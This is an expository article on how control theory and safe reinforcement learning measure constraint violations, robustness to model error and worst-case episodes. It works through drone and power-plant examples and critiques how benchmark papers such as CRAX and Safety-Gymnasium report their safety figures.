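# Measuring safety, robustness and data efficiency in controllers and learning agents

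## Controllers, constraints and sources of uncertainty

A controller is a rule that determines what a machine does next from what it observes. Autopilots contain controllers, as does the software that steers warehouse robots. Control engineers usually derive the rule from equations that describe the machine. Researchers in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, let a program find the rule by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. These researchers call the resulting rule a policy, a term interchangeable with "controller".

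Most machines must also operate within constraints. A car must keep to its lane, and a robot arm must not strike the person working beside it. Any proof or simulation showing that a policy satisfies such constraints relies on a model of the machine and its surroundings, and that model is always somewhat wrong. Evaluating a policy therefore requires measuring how often and how badly it violates its constraints, how much its behaviour worsens when the world differs from the model, and how much experience it needed to learn that behaviour. Control theory and safe reinforcement learning measure all three but define them differently, and the differences begin with how each field states the problem.

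### A drone with an unknown payload

Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, give a statement of the problem that covers both fields. Time runs in steps $k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ At each step the system has a state $x_k$, the policy picks an action $u_k$, and the state moves on according to

$$x_{k+1} = f_k(x_k, u_k, w_k),$$

where $w_k$ is a random disturbance such as a gust of wind. One of their examples of missing knowledge is a robot carrying a payload whose mass distribution nobody has supplied.

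The simplest version of this is a drone that only moves up and down, one of the test systems in *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021). Its state is its height $z$ and its vertical speed, its action is the total thrust $T$, and Newton's law gives the acceleration as $\ddot z = T/m - g$. Suppose the designer assumed a mass of 1 kg and a customer adds 0.3 kg. The thrust that should hold the drone still, 9.81 newtons, now leaves it accelerating downwards at about 2.3 metres per second squared, and it drops more than a metre in the first second. A policy that responds to the measured height will add thrust, but an evaluation has to test whether it adds enough, soon enough.

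Brunke and colleagues split the true dynamics into a part the designer has and a part the designer lacks:

$$f_k(x_k, u_k, w_k) = \bar f_k(x_k, u_k) + \hat f_k(x_k, u_k, w_k).$$

Here $\bar f$ is the nominal model and $\hat f$ is everything it leaves out. For the drone, the error in the predicted acceleration is $T(1/m - 1/\bar m)$, where $\bar m$ is the assumed mass. This error grows with the thrust $T$.

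A wrong mass is a relatively mild model error because correcting one number would fix it. A payload swinging on a cable is harder to model because no value of $m$ reproduces its motion. Sensors also add noise, and the surroundings may include people or vehicles whose plans the designer cannot know. Control theory typically assumes that the uncertainty is bounded. The designer specifies an uncertainty set $\mathbb{D}$, such as every payload from nothing to half a kilogram, and looks for a controller that works for the whole set (robust control), or lets the controller revise its estimate of the mass in flight (adaptive control). Reinforcement learning mostly starts without $\bar f$ and learns from interaction, which makes it flexible but provides little basis for a guarantee.

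Two more ingredients complete the problem. The task objective scores how well the policy does its job:

$$J = l_N(x_N) + \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} l_k(x_k, u_k),$$

where $l_k$ might be the squared distance from a flight path at step $k$ and $l_N$ scores the final state. Control theorists call $J$ a cost function, an unfortunate clash, since in safe reinforcement learning "cost" means a charge for unsafe behaviour. The word has only the second meaning from here on. Reinforcement learning maximises a reward $r$, which is the same idea with the sign reversed.

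Each constraint has the form $c(x, u) \le 0$. If the drone must keep its altitude $z$ at or above 2 metres, then $c = 2 - z$, which is positive when the drone is too low. A limit on thrust takes the same form. The function $c$ can also depend on the disturbance. Brunke and colleagues count stability as a safety constraint too, which roughly means requiring that the state stays bounded or settles.

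### Three kinds of safety requirement

Nothing so far specifies how strictly a constraint must hold. Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels, and mixing them up causes most of the confusion in comparing safety figures.

At the strictest, Level III, the constraint always holds:

$$c^j(x_k, u_k, w_k) \le 0 \quad \text{for every step } k \text{ and every constraint } j.$$

For the drone this means never below 2 metres, at any moment, with any payload and any wind in the uncertainty set.

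Level II asks for the same thing with a stated probability:

$$\Pr\big(c^j(x_k, u_k, w_k) \le 0\big) \ge p^j \quad \text{for every step } k.$$

The formula applies to each step separately, so it doesn't determine how many flights are free of violations. With $p = 0.99$ and flights of 100 steps, the requirement can hold when all the violations fall in 1% of flights and the other 99% have none. It also holds when every flight has exactly one violation, at a random step.

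Level I only encourages the policy to respect the constraint. One way is to permit an overrun, $c^j \le \epsilon_j$ with $\epsilon_j \ge 0$, and add a penalty to the task objective that grows with $\epsilon_j$. The other way, far more common in reinforcement learning, is to bound the expected total over an episode, meaning one complete run of the task:

$$J_{c^j} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} c^j(x_k, u_k, w_k)\right] \le d_j.$$

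If $c$ is negative when the drone is comfortably high, a long stretch of safe flying can offset a spell near the ground under this formula. Benchmarks avoid this by summing a cost that is never negative, often 1 at a step that breaks the constraint and 0 otherwise. The threshold $d$ is then the cost budget.

A single system often has constraints at different levels. Limits on actions are typically hard, since a motor, for example, cannot exceed its maximum thrust whatever the policy outputs, while limits on the state may be soft.

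### The constrained Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning has its own standard wrapping for the expected-total version. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a cost $C(x, u) \ge 0$ and a budget $d$. The task is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

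$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_k \gamma^k r(x_k, u_k)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_k \gamma^k C(x_k, u_k)\right] \le d.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation 300 steps into the flight counts about a twentieth as much as one at the start.

Published definitions differ in small ways that affect what a reported number means. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2023) allows several costs, each with its own threshold, and averages over a distribution of starting states. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani et al., 2026) requires the bound to hold from every starting state, but measures the average undiscounted cost over test episodes. A policy could therefore exceed the bound from difficult starting states and still pass if its costs from easy ones were low enough.

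### What a figure of one kind leaves open

The two communities mostly work at different levels. In the survey by Brunke and colleagues, methods that start from a model of the dynamics and methods that certify a policy after it is learned are generally designed for Level II or III, while reinforcement learning without a prior model stays at Level I. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) likewise finds that most CMDP methods bound a cumulative cost and only a few address the cost of each step.

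An expected total does not determine the probability of exceeding a budget. A policy meets an expected budget of 25 steps below the height limit per flight if it spends 25 steps too low on every flight, but also if it flies 39 clean flights out of 40 and spends 1,000 steps too low on the other. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which an agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or go right and stop. If total damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every episode has damage of exactly 5. If only the *expected* damage must stay within 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Its average damage is also 5, but going left with that probability implies that about a third of episodes exceed 5 and roughly one in forty reaches 20.

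One intermediate requirement, described by Wachi, Shen and Sui in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), keeps the running total but requires it to stay within the threshold with probability 1. This rules out the disastrous fortieth flight but still permits violations on every flight, up to the threshold.

In special cases, a bound on expected cost also bounds the probability of failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) assigns a cost of 1 to reaching an unsafe state from which the system never returns to safety, so an episode can incur the cost only once. The expected cost then equals the probability of failure, provided discounting is handled carefully. This works for a crash, but not for a violation that can recur, such as a drone dipping below 2 metres and climbing back.

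To handle repeated violations, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a cost that gives credit for safe steps. Over $T+1$ steps, each unsafe step costs $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ and each safe step earns back $\delta/(T+1)$. If the expected total is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most $\delta$, so the probability of having any unsafe step is also at most $\delta$. With discounting, this holds only approximately unless the designer tightens the constraint. The converse is false, because a policy that fails on a fraction $\delta$ of flights, but for many steps each time, satisfies the probability limit and breaks the cost bound. A large budget gives little information about the chance of a violation. By the same argument, a budget of 25 expected unsafe steps only shows that the probability is at most 25, which is already true of any probability.

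Averaging over time loses information in a similar way. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the probability of safety with its average over the steps of an episode, because standard algorithms can optimise the average. The paper notes that meeting the average is necessary for safety but not sufficient. For example, the 100-step flight with one bad step every time is safe on 99% of its steps, but no flight is safe from start to finish.

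A hard guarantee does not provide the figures that reinforcement learning researchers report. For example, a proof that constraints hold for payloads up to 0.5 kg does not give the violation rate at 0.7 kg.

### The methods

A few methods recur in the experiments. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is the textbook baseline. It assumes linear dynamics and a quadratic task objective, and under those assumptions the best controller multiplies the state by a fixed matrix. The standard version does not account for constraints.

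At every step, model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the system to plan a short sequence of actions that respects the constraints, applies the first action, and plans again from the resulting state. The quality of its plans depends on the accuracy of the model. GP-MPC adds a Gaussian process, a statistical model that learns the part missing from the original model, $\hat f$, from data and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. Where the uncertainty is large, GP-MPC tightens the constraints to keep the system further from the limit.

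Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the usual baseline from reinforcement learning. It trains a neural network to map states to actions, with no model of the dynamics, and restricts how far each update can move the policy. Plain PPO ignores constraints. Lagrangian methods put them in by optimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J^\pi + \lambda\,(J_C^\pi - d),$$

where $J_C^\pi$ is the policy's expected total cost and the multiplier $\lambda$ acts as a price on it. The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls when it is under. PPO with this addition goes by the name PPO-Lagrangian, or PPOLag. A refinement, PPOPID, sets the price with a proportional-integral-derivative controller, a standard device of control engineering.

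Domain randomisation keeps the same learning algorithm but trains the policy on many copies of the system with randomly altered masses, lengths or friction, in the hope that the real system falls within the range of these variations.

A safety filter sits between a policy and the machine. When the policy proposes an action $u_{\text{learn}}$, the filter applies the closest action that keeps the next state inside a safe set, for every model error in the uncertainty set:

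$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{learn}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1} \in \Omega_{\text{safe}} \ \text{ for all } \hat f \in \mathbb{D}.$$

The safe set $\Omega_{\text{safe}}$ contains only states from which some controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. A drone at 2.1 metres satisfies the height constraint but is outside the safe set if it is falling too fast for any controller to stop it in time.

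### Two test suites

Comparing such different methods requires a common set of tasks. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) was an early one for learning agents on simulated robots. Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the field's main formalism in the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which partly explains why expected total cost became the usual test. Safety Gym had three robots and three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing buttons, pushing a box) among hazards that incur a cost. The software that linked it to its physics engine, MuJoCo, lost support after 2021. Safety-Gymnasium (2023) rebuilt the suite without that software and added robots, camera-based tasks and tasks for several agents at once.

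Yuan and colleagues designed safe-control-gym (2021) for a different purpose, to compare control methods with learning methods. Its three small systems are a cart that must balance a pole, the up-and-down drone, and a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has to tilt to go sideways. All are unstable. The tasks are stabilisation, which means holding the system at a fixed point, and tracking, which means following a path such as a circle or a figure of eight. Control methods minimise a quadratic task objective, and learning methods receive its negative as reward. At each step, the simulator checks every constraint $c^j(x, u) \le 0$, on actions as well as states.

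Two of the suite's features matter most for questions about wrong models. First, it gives a controller the equations of motion in symbolic form, which Safety Gym did not, and the experimenter can make those equations wrong. In one set-up, Brunke and colleagues give the controller a drone model with 150% of the true mass and moment of inertia. Second, the suite can disturb the simulated system itself in repeatable ways. The experimenter can randomize the starting state, the masses and the pole length, add noise, steps or impulses to the actions or measurements, and apply outside forces that imitate wind or come from an adversary.

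CRAX, which Tomilin and colleagues released in June 2026, descends from the Safety Gym line. It runs the physics and the training on a graphics processor, which makes long training and many repetitions practical. It has eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, and each level changes mainly one parameter.

| Task and robot | What incurs a cost | Level 1 → Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (rolling sphere) | Touching or entering hazards | 12 → 20 hazards |
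| Circle (rolling sphere) | Leaving the arena or entering hazards | Smaller arena, 0 → 2 hazards |
| Push (rolling sphere and block) | Touching or entering hazards | Goal at rest → moving |
| Velocity (humanoid) | Exceeding a speed limit | 1.41 → 0.71 m/s |
| Height (humanoid) | Rising above a ceiling | 1.30 → 1.00 m |
| Pathway (two-legged walker) | Stepping in hazard zones, falling | Gaps between zones up to 6 m → 2 m |
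| Lift (six-legged robot) | Putting restricted feet down | 2 → 4 restricted feet |
| Reach (two-link arm) | Crossing hazards | 4 → 10 hazards |

The levels make the task harder. The policies have no model that could be wrong, and the main experiments test each policy on the task it trained on. CRAX scores are therefore evidence about learning to be safe from scratch, with little bearing on changes after training, such as a drone picking up a payload.

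Tomilin and colleagues train plain PPO and seven safety-aware methods for 500 million steps each. They repeat every run with ten seeds, the random starting values that make training runs differ, and average the final policy's reward and cost over 128 evaluation episodes. A policy counts as safe when its average cost per episode stays below 25. The meaning of this threshold depends on the task. The speed limit task adds a fixed penalty for every step above the limit, so its cost is in effect a count of those steps. In Height, the penalty grows with the distance above the ceiling, so a long, slight overrun can add as much cost as a short, large one.

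## How often, how badly and for how long constraints are broken

A policy can keep its average cost within budget and still have a few disastrous episodes. Suppose that episodes last 1,000 steps and that every step that breaks a constraint, such as a drone's height limit, costs 1. Policy A breaks the constraint for 20 steps in every episode. Policy B breaks it for all 1,000 steps in one episode out of 50 and never in the other 49. Both have a mean cost of 20 per episode, so both meet a budget of 25.

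### The measures, applied to both policies

Take a test of $N$ episodes, with $T_i$ steps in episode $i$. Let $v_{i,k}$ equal 1 if the policy breaks the constraint at step $k$ of that episode, meaning $c(x_{i,k}, u_{i,k}) > 0$, and 0 otherwise. The step violation rate is the share of all steps that are unsafe, and the episode violation rate is the share of episodes with at least one unsafe step:

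$$\text{step rate} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_k v_{i,k}}{\sum_i T_i}, \qquad \text{episode rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_k v_{i,k}.$$

The estimate of expected cost per episode is the average of the episode totals, $\bar C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i C_i$. When each unsafe step costs 1 and all episodes have the same length, this average equals the rate of unsafe steps times the episode length, so reporting both measures gives the same information twice.

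None of these figures depends on how far past the limit the policy goes. The violation magnitude does. It is the mean excess over the limit during unsafe steps:

$$\text{magnitude} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_k \max\big(0,\, c(x_{i,k}, u_{i,k})\big)}{\sum_i \sum_k v_{i,k}}.$$

For the drone, the magnitude of violation is the average distance below the limit, in metres, over the time it spends below. The description of A and B doesn't give this distance, so A might dip by a centimetre or by a metre. Papers on reinforcement learning often report the magnitude in units of cost instead, as the amount $\max(0, C_i - d)$ by which an episode's total cost $C_i$ exceeds the budget $d$.

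Duration depends on the order of the steps. Let $L_i$ be the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps in episode $i$. Finally, tail measures describe the worst episodes. The value at risk, $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha$, is the cost that at most a share $\alpha$ of episodes exceed, and the conditional value at risk is the average cost over the worst share $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(C)\,du.$$

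With 50 episodes and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the mean cost of the worst five. (Some authors label the same quantity 0.9.)

| Question | Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What share of operating time is unsafe? | Step violation rate | 2% | 2% |
| How much cost does an episode bring on average? | Expected cost | 20 | 20 |
| How likely is an episode to contain any violation? | Episode violation rate | 100% | 2% |
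| How many unsafe steps does a violating episode contain? | Severity per violating episode | 20 | 1,000 |
| How often does an episode exceed the budget of 25? | Share of episodes over budget | 0% | 2% |
| By how much does it then exceed it? | Mean excess over budget | none | 975 |
| How long can a single violation last? | Longest run in any episode | 1 to 20 | 1,000 |
| How bad are the worst 10% of episodes? | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ of cost | 20 | 200 |

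Which policy is safer depends on how the harm arises. If one step below the limit is enough to hit somebody, B is safer because it is fifty times less likely to go below the limit on a given flight. If the constraint is a limit on motor temperature and damage starts after a minute of overheating, A may never damage a motor, while B ruins one every fifty flights.

Averaging can also hide differences in how long violations last. If A's 20 unsafe steps in each episode are consecutive, its longest unsafe run averages 20 steps. B's longest run is 1,000 steps in one episode and 0 in the others, which also averages 20.

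Published papers use "violation rate" to mean different things. In *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), it is the share of 100 test episodes in which a team of simulated agents ever incurs a positive safety penalty. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), it is the share of training episodes whose total cost exceeds 25. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (Sun, Khairy and colleagues, 2024), it is the share of time in violation. Policy B has a violation rate of 2% under all three definitions, while Policy A has 100% under the first, 0% under the second and 2% under the third.

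### From one step to a whole episode

A high probability of safety at each step can still mean a low probability of safety over a whole episode. If each step is unsafe with probability $q$, independently of the others, the probability of completing $T$ steps without a violation is $(1-q)^T$. With 99.9% safety at each of 1,000 steps, this is $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$, so about 63% of episodes contain a violation. For 99% of episodes to finish without a violation, $q$ would have to be about one in 100,000.

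How safe an episode is at a given per-step safety rate also depends on the step length. Sun and colleagues' simulated power plant originally runs for 11,250 steps per episode, but most of their experiments keep only every fifth step, which leaves 2,250. If steps were independent, 99.9% safety per step would leave about 10% of episodes without a violation at 2,250 steps, but only about one in 77,000 at 11,250. A per-step figure therefore needs a stated step length, and durations are easier to compare in seconds than in steps.

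In practice, successive steps are correlated. A drone that has sunk below 2 metres is very likely to still be below 2 metres at the next step, because it cannot climb back instantly. Unsafe steps therefore cluster in bursts, which leaves more episodes with none. If 0.1% of steps are unsafe, an episode of 1,000 steps has one unsafe step on average. If those steps come in bursts of about ten, there is roughly one burst for every ten episodes, and about 90% of episodes have no unsafe steps, compared with 37% if steps were independent.

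A cause that lasts for a whole episode has a stronger effect. If one flight in fifty carries a payload too heavy for the motors, the violations all fall in that flight, which is policy B. The opposite arrangement is also common. A racing track with one bend that the policy always takes too wide produces a violation on every lap, which is policy A. For episodes of equal length, a step rate $q$ only confines the episode rate to a range:

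$$q \;\le\; \text{episode rate} \;\le\; \min(1,\, Tq).$$

When 2% of steps violate a constraint, the share of episodes with a violation can be anywhere from 2% (as in B) to 100% (as in A). Counting violating episodes directly is safer than raising a per-step probability to the power of $T$, which assumes that steps are independent and can give an estimate that is too high or too low.

Sun and colleagues require the probability that every step in an episode is safe to be at least $1 - K\delta$, where $K$ is the number of constraints. Since a learning algorithm cannot easily optimise that probability, they limit the expected number of unsafe steps to $\delta$ for each constraint. This is sufficient because the probability of at least one unsafe step never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps. The argument has the great advantage of not assuming that violations are independent, but the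 bound is very loose when they are correlated. For policy B, the expected number is 20, although the true probability of a violation is 0.02. A policy can be certified at 2% this way only if it breaks the constraint on average at most once in 50 episodes of 1,000 steps. Discounting makes the limit stricter still, and Sun and colleagues themselves describe it as over-conservative.

Their best policy does not come near it. It violates constraints 0.15% of the time, or in about 3.4 of every 2,250 steps. Because the expected number of violations is above 1, the bound gives no information about the probability of an episode without violations. They tested on 30 episodes and could have counted the ones without violations. Instead, they report a combined reward-and-cost score, a distance and a share of time, but not the probability in their own formulation.

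Safety theorems are easy to misread in a similar way. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy its method selects during learning keeps its expected cost within the budget. This probability is over the randomness of learning and of sampling models, not over single episodes. The paper states that an individual run may exceed the budget, and a method that always selected policy B could satisfy the theorem.

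### How far past the limit

The power-plant study shows why the rate of violations should be reported with their size. The plant is a simulated 320-megawatt nuclear reactor cooled by molten salt, and the policy has to follow the grid's changing demand for power. Because repeated heating and cooling wears out components, the temperature at a heat exchanger must stay above a minimum at the inlet and below a maximum at the outlet. Sun and colleagues count 1 for breaking a constraint at a step, regardless of how far the temperature is past its limit. They therefore add a "mean distance of violation", which averages the size of that gap.

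Two of their policies break constraints for similar shares of the time but by very different amounts. The one that uses a neural network with memory breaks a constraint 8.0% of the time, and its mean distance past the limits is 0.0016. The one trained with a fixed penalty weight of 0.2 breaks a constraint 9.2% of the time, and its mean distance is 0.2611, about 160 times as large.

The best policy has no memory and learns its penalty weights. It has a distance of 0.000033 and spends 0.15% of the time in violation. With a fixed weight of 0.4, the distance is almost the same (0.000036) but the share of time in violation more than doubles to 0.33%, so only the share of time distinguishes the two policies. Sun and colleagues give no unit for the distance, and their formula does not show how it combines the steps within an episode, so the numbers are useful for little beyond comparing these policies.

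Zhang and colleagues measure the size of violations in units of cost. Their method sets the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on cost during training, with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a control engineering technique that treats everything missing from the model as one disturbance, estimates it as the system runs, and cancels it. They compare it with the ordinary Lagrangian update and the PID version on simulated cars and other robots, with a cost budget of 25. The figures below cover training episodes, which have their own measurement problems.

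The paper's formula for magnitude averages the excess over budget across violating episodes only, but the published numbers don't fit it. In a task where a simulated car drives in a circle, the learning algorithm TD3 with the ordinary Lagrangian update exceeds the budget of 25 in 53% of episodes, with a magnitude of 17.2 and an average cost of 38.1. If the violating episodes averaged 25 + 17.2 = 42.2, the other 47% would have to average about 33, although they supposedly stayed below 25. The numbers make sense if the magnitude averages over all episodes and counts compliant ones as zero.

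The average excess over all episodes falls when violations become rarer, even if each one is as bad as before. Dividing this average by the violation rate gives the approximate excess per violating episode. Each PPO cell in the table gives the share of episodes over budget, the published magnitude, and this quotient.

| Task | Ordinary Lagrangian | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, pressing buttons | 90% / 59.8 / 67 | 85% / 45.3 / 53 | 50% / 14.8 / 30 |
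| Car, driving in a circle | 47% / 15.9 / 34 | 53% / 12.3 / 23 | 21% / 7.7 / 36 |
| Racing car, reaching a goal | 81% / 31.2 / 39 | 72% / 27.1 / 37 | 47% / 12.3 / 26 |
| Racing car, pushing a box | 58% / 15.5 / 27 | 71% / 28.2 / 40 | 47% / 12.5 / 26 |

ADRC has the lowest rate and the lowest published magnitude in every row. In the circle task, however, the improvement appears to come entirely from rarer violations. Episodes that exceed the budget do so by about 36 on average, which is no better than under the ordinary update and worse than under PID. In the box task, ADRC and the ordinary update are level on this measure. These estimates are rough because they divide one five-seed average by another, and the seeds vary widely (the 7.7 has a standard deviation of 6.5). But Zhang and colleagues' headline reductions, up to 74% in the rate and up to 89% in the magnitude, partly reflect the same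 improvement, because rarer violations also lower the published magnitude.

On the circle task, ADRC's average cost is 18.9, which is within the budget of 25, but about one episode in five exceeds that budget.

### Runs of consecutive unsafe steps

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) argue in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that the order of unsafe steps should be measured separately. In their example, an agent moves towards a target and should avoid a circular zone in its way. They compare two paths with similar total costs. One cuts deep into the zone and includes eight unsafe steps in a row, while the other touches the edge several times, never for more than three steps.

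There are two arguments for preferring a path with a few brief violations to one that stays in violation for a long time. The first is that the long violation is likely to do more harm, which is a safety concern and depends on the application. The second is that an agent that repeatedly reaches the constraint boundary learns where it is. This argument is about learning efficiently, and would apply even in a simulator where violations hurt nobody.

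Their measure is the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each batch $D$ of training episodes, they divide the longest unsafe run in each episode by the episode's length and keep the largest value:

$$\mathrm{MCC}_D = \max_{\tau \in D} \frac{d_\tau^{\max}}{l_\tau}, \qquad \mathrm{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_D\left[\mathrm{MCC}_D\right].$$

Here $d_\tau^{\max}$ is the longest run in episode $\tau$, and $l_\tau$ is the length of the episode. EMCC is computed separately for each third of training, and the published results are averages over only the worst 10% of batches.

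The experiments cover five algorithms with three seeds each, on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks and on Circle2D, a small test built around the circular zone. Circle2D has four levels of difficulty, episodes of 50 steps and a cost budget of 5. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) enforces the budget at each update, while WCSAC trains against the CVaR of cost instead of the mean. At the hardest level of Circle2D, both have a cost rate of 0.11 per step during training, but their unsafe runs differ in length. In the last third of training, CPO's EMCC is 0.20 and WCSAC's is 0.50, which correspond to unsafe runs of about 10 and 25 steps. The order reverses after training, when CPO's final policy has an average cost of 8.3, which is over the budget, and WCSAC's has an average cost of 0.01.

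EMCC can also be misleading. At the second-hardest level of Circle2D, TRPO-Lag, a Lagrangian method, has the shortest runs of violations in the later stages but also the highest cost rate of the five algorithms, 0.21. Its final policy incurs a cost of 9 per episode, and its EMCC of 0.18 corresponds to 9 steps out of 50. The agent has learned to drive through the forbidden zone by the shortest route every time. Eckel and colleagues acknowledge the problem and advise reading EMCC together with the cost curve.

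Dividing by episode length helps when episodes can end early. On a task with a hopping robot under a speed limit, TRPO-Lag shows lower costs early in training than SAC-LB, which uses a smooth barrier to discourage violations. But TRPO-Lag's episodes are also shorter, so they have less time to accumulate cost. In the first third of training, its EMCC is 0.85 against 0.76 for SAC-LB, and Eckel and colleagues conclude that SAC-LB explores more safely at that stage. By the last third the order has reversed, with TRPO-Lag at 0.24 and SAC-LB at 0.90. Normalising hides how long violations last, however, since an episode in which every step is unsafe scores 1 whether it has 10 steps or 1,000. Reports should therefore give the length of the unsafe run, in steps or seconds, alongside the ratio.

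Differences in batch size create a more awkward problem. On Circle2D, CPO and TRPO-Lag collect ten episodes per batch and the other three algorithms collect one. The largest value among ten episodes tends to exceed the value of a single episode, even for an unchanged policy. For example, a batch of one contains Policy B's bad episode 2% of the time, which gives a plain EMCC of 0.02, while a batch of ten contains it 18% of the time, which gives 0.18. The comparison between CPO and WCSAC still holds, because CPO scored lower even though its larger batches put it at a disadvantage. Comparisons in which the algorithm with larger batches scored higher are less secure.

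Short runs of violations are safer for some constraints but not for others. During training on a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a simple robot circles inside boundaries, SAC-Lag breaks the constraint about twice as often as TRPO-Lag (0.33 against 0.17 per step), but in much shorter runs (an EMCC of 0.21 against 0.58 in the last third). If harm builds up with time spent out of bounds, as with heat or radiation, the shorter runs are an advantage. If each entry is a new collision, many short runs are worse than one long one, and the number of separate entries is the figure to report.

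Eckel and colleagues planned to turn EMCC into a training objective. Neither Zhang and colleagues (2026) nor Wang and colleagues (2026) include a run-length metric.

### The worst episodes

Tail measures are meant to identify policies with a low average cost but occasional episodes of very high cost. *SHAPO* (2026) treats avoiding such policies during training as a separate goal, alongside low total cost.

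Value at risk is a poor measure for this purpose because it ignores costs beyond its cut-off, which is where policy B's disaster lies. At $\alpha = 0.1$ it is 20 for policy A and 0 for policy B, because more than 90% of B's episodes have zero cost. CVaR includes the disaster. For policy B it is $20/\alpha$ as long as $\alpha$ is at least 0.02, so it is 40 for the worst half of episodes, 200 for the worst tenth and 1,000 for the worst fiftieth. For policy A it is 20 at every $\alpha$. A CVaR figure is therefore close to meaningless unless its $\alpha$ is also reported.

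Many papers, including that of Eckel and colleagues, define CVaR as the average cost of episodes that cost at least the value at risk. This definition agrees with the integral above for smoothly distributed costs, but it can give the wrong answer when most episodes cost zero. For policy B at $\alpha = 0.1$, the value at risk is 0, so the definition includes every episode and returns the plain mean of 20. Many safety tests produce this kind of data, so the calculation should average the worst share of episodes directly.

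Eckel and colleagues report each final policy's mean cost over all episodes and over the worst half, and more can be inferred from the two figures than they infer. On a navigation task with hazards, CPO has a lower mean cost than SAC-Lag (42.6 against 57.1), but the two are about equally bad in their worst halves (85.2 and 83.0). CPO's advantage therefore comes from its better episodes. Since 85.2 is exactly twice 42.6, the better half of CPO's episodes must have had zero cost, whereas SAC-Lag's better half averaged about 31. These figures are imprecise because they come from only ten test episodes for each of three seeds. Both algorithms also exceed the cost budget of 25.

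Some methods account for the tail of the cost distribution during training. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends WCSAC with a separate policy for collecting data. This policy steers towards higher reward where an optimistic estimate of the CVaR of cost is within the limit, and towards lower cost elsewhere. The estimate uses the low end of the plausible range for the cost, so that the agent does not avoid actions merely because their costs are uncertain.

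Tail measures can't reflect an event that never occurred in the test. If each of B's episodes has a 2% chance of going wrong, a test of ten episodes misses the bad outcome 82% of the time, and the mean, variance and CVaR are then all zero. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) gives this as the reason its learning algorithm does not rely on the observed variance of costs, which can be zero for an unsafe action until its rare, high-cost outcome occurs. The algorithm uses variance to refine its reward estimates, but for cost it uses bounds that depend on how often it has tried the action. The number of episodes a test needs depends on the statistical confidence required.

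### Adding several constraints into one cost

Most machines have more than one constraint, and most benchmarks report one cost. The usual construction is a weighted sum,

$$C = \sum_j w_j\, C_j,$$

with a single budget for the total. Often all the weights are 1, or whatever the designer of the simulator happened to choose. In the car task with buttons, Zhang and colleagues' policies must avoid pressing the wrong button, entering hazard zones and hitting moving obstacles, and one budget of 25 covers everything. In Wang and colleagues' navigation tasks, collisions with obstacles and with other agents go into a single penalty.

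A cost summed over several constraints does not show which one the policy broke. A warehouse robot with a cost of 20 per shift could have brushed against cardboard boxes 20 times, or against boxes 10 times and people 10 times. A single budget also lets the policy trade one kind of violation for another, and a learning algorithm will break whichever constraint earns the most reward per unit of cost. Separate budgets prevent this, because touching fewer boxes does not raise the limit on contact with people.

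Averaging across constraints also hides which one was broken. Sun and colleagues train with a separate multiplier for each temperature constraint, but their mean distance of violation averages the inlet and the outlet. An inlet 2 degrees too cold with no violation at the outlet gives the same figure as a violation of 1 degree at each. Combined rates also need a counting convention, because a step that breaks two constraints counts twice in a sum but once in a test for "any violation". The rate of any violation lies between the largest single rate and the sum of the rates, so readers can bound it from the separate rates but can infer little about those rates from it.

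A learned multiplier rises while its constraint is over budget, so its final value reflects how strongly the reward conflicts with that constraint, not how important the constraint is. A trivial constraint that is hard to satisfy can therefore end with a higher multiplier than a vital one that the policy never comes close to breaking, whose multiplier can end at zero.

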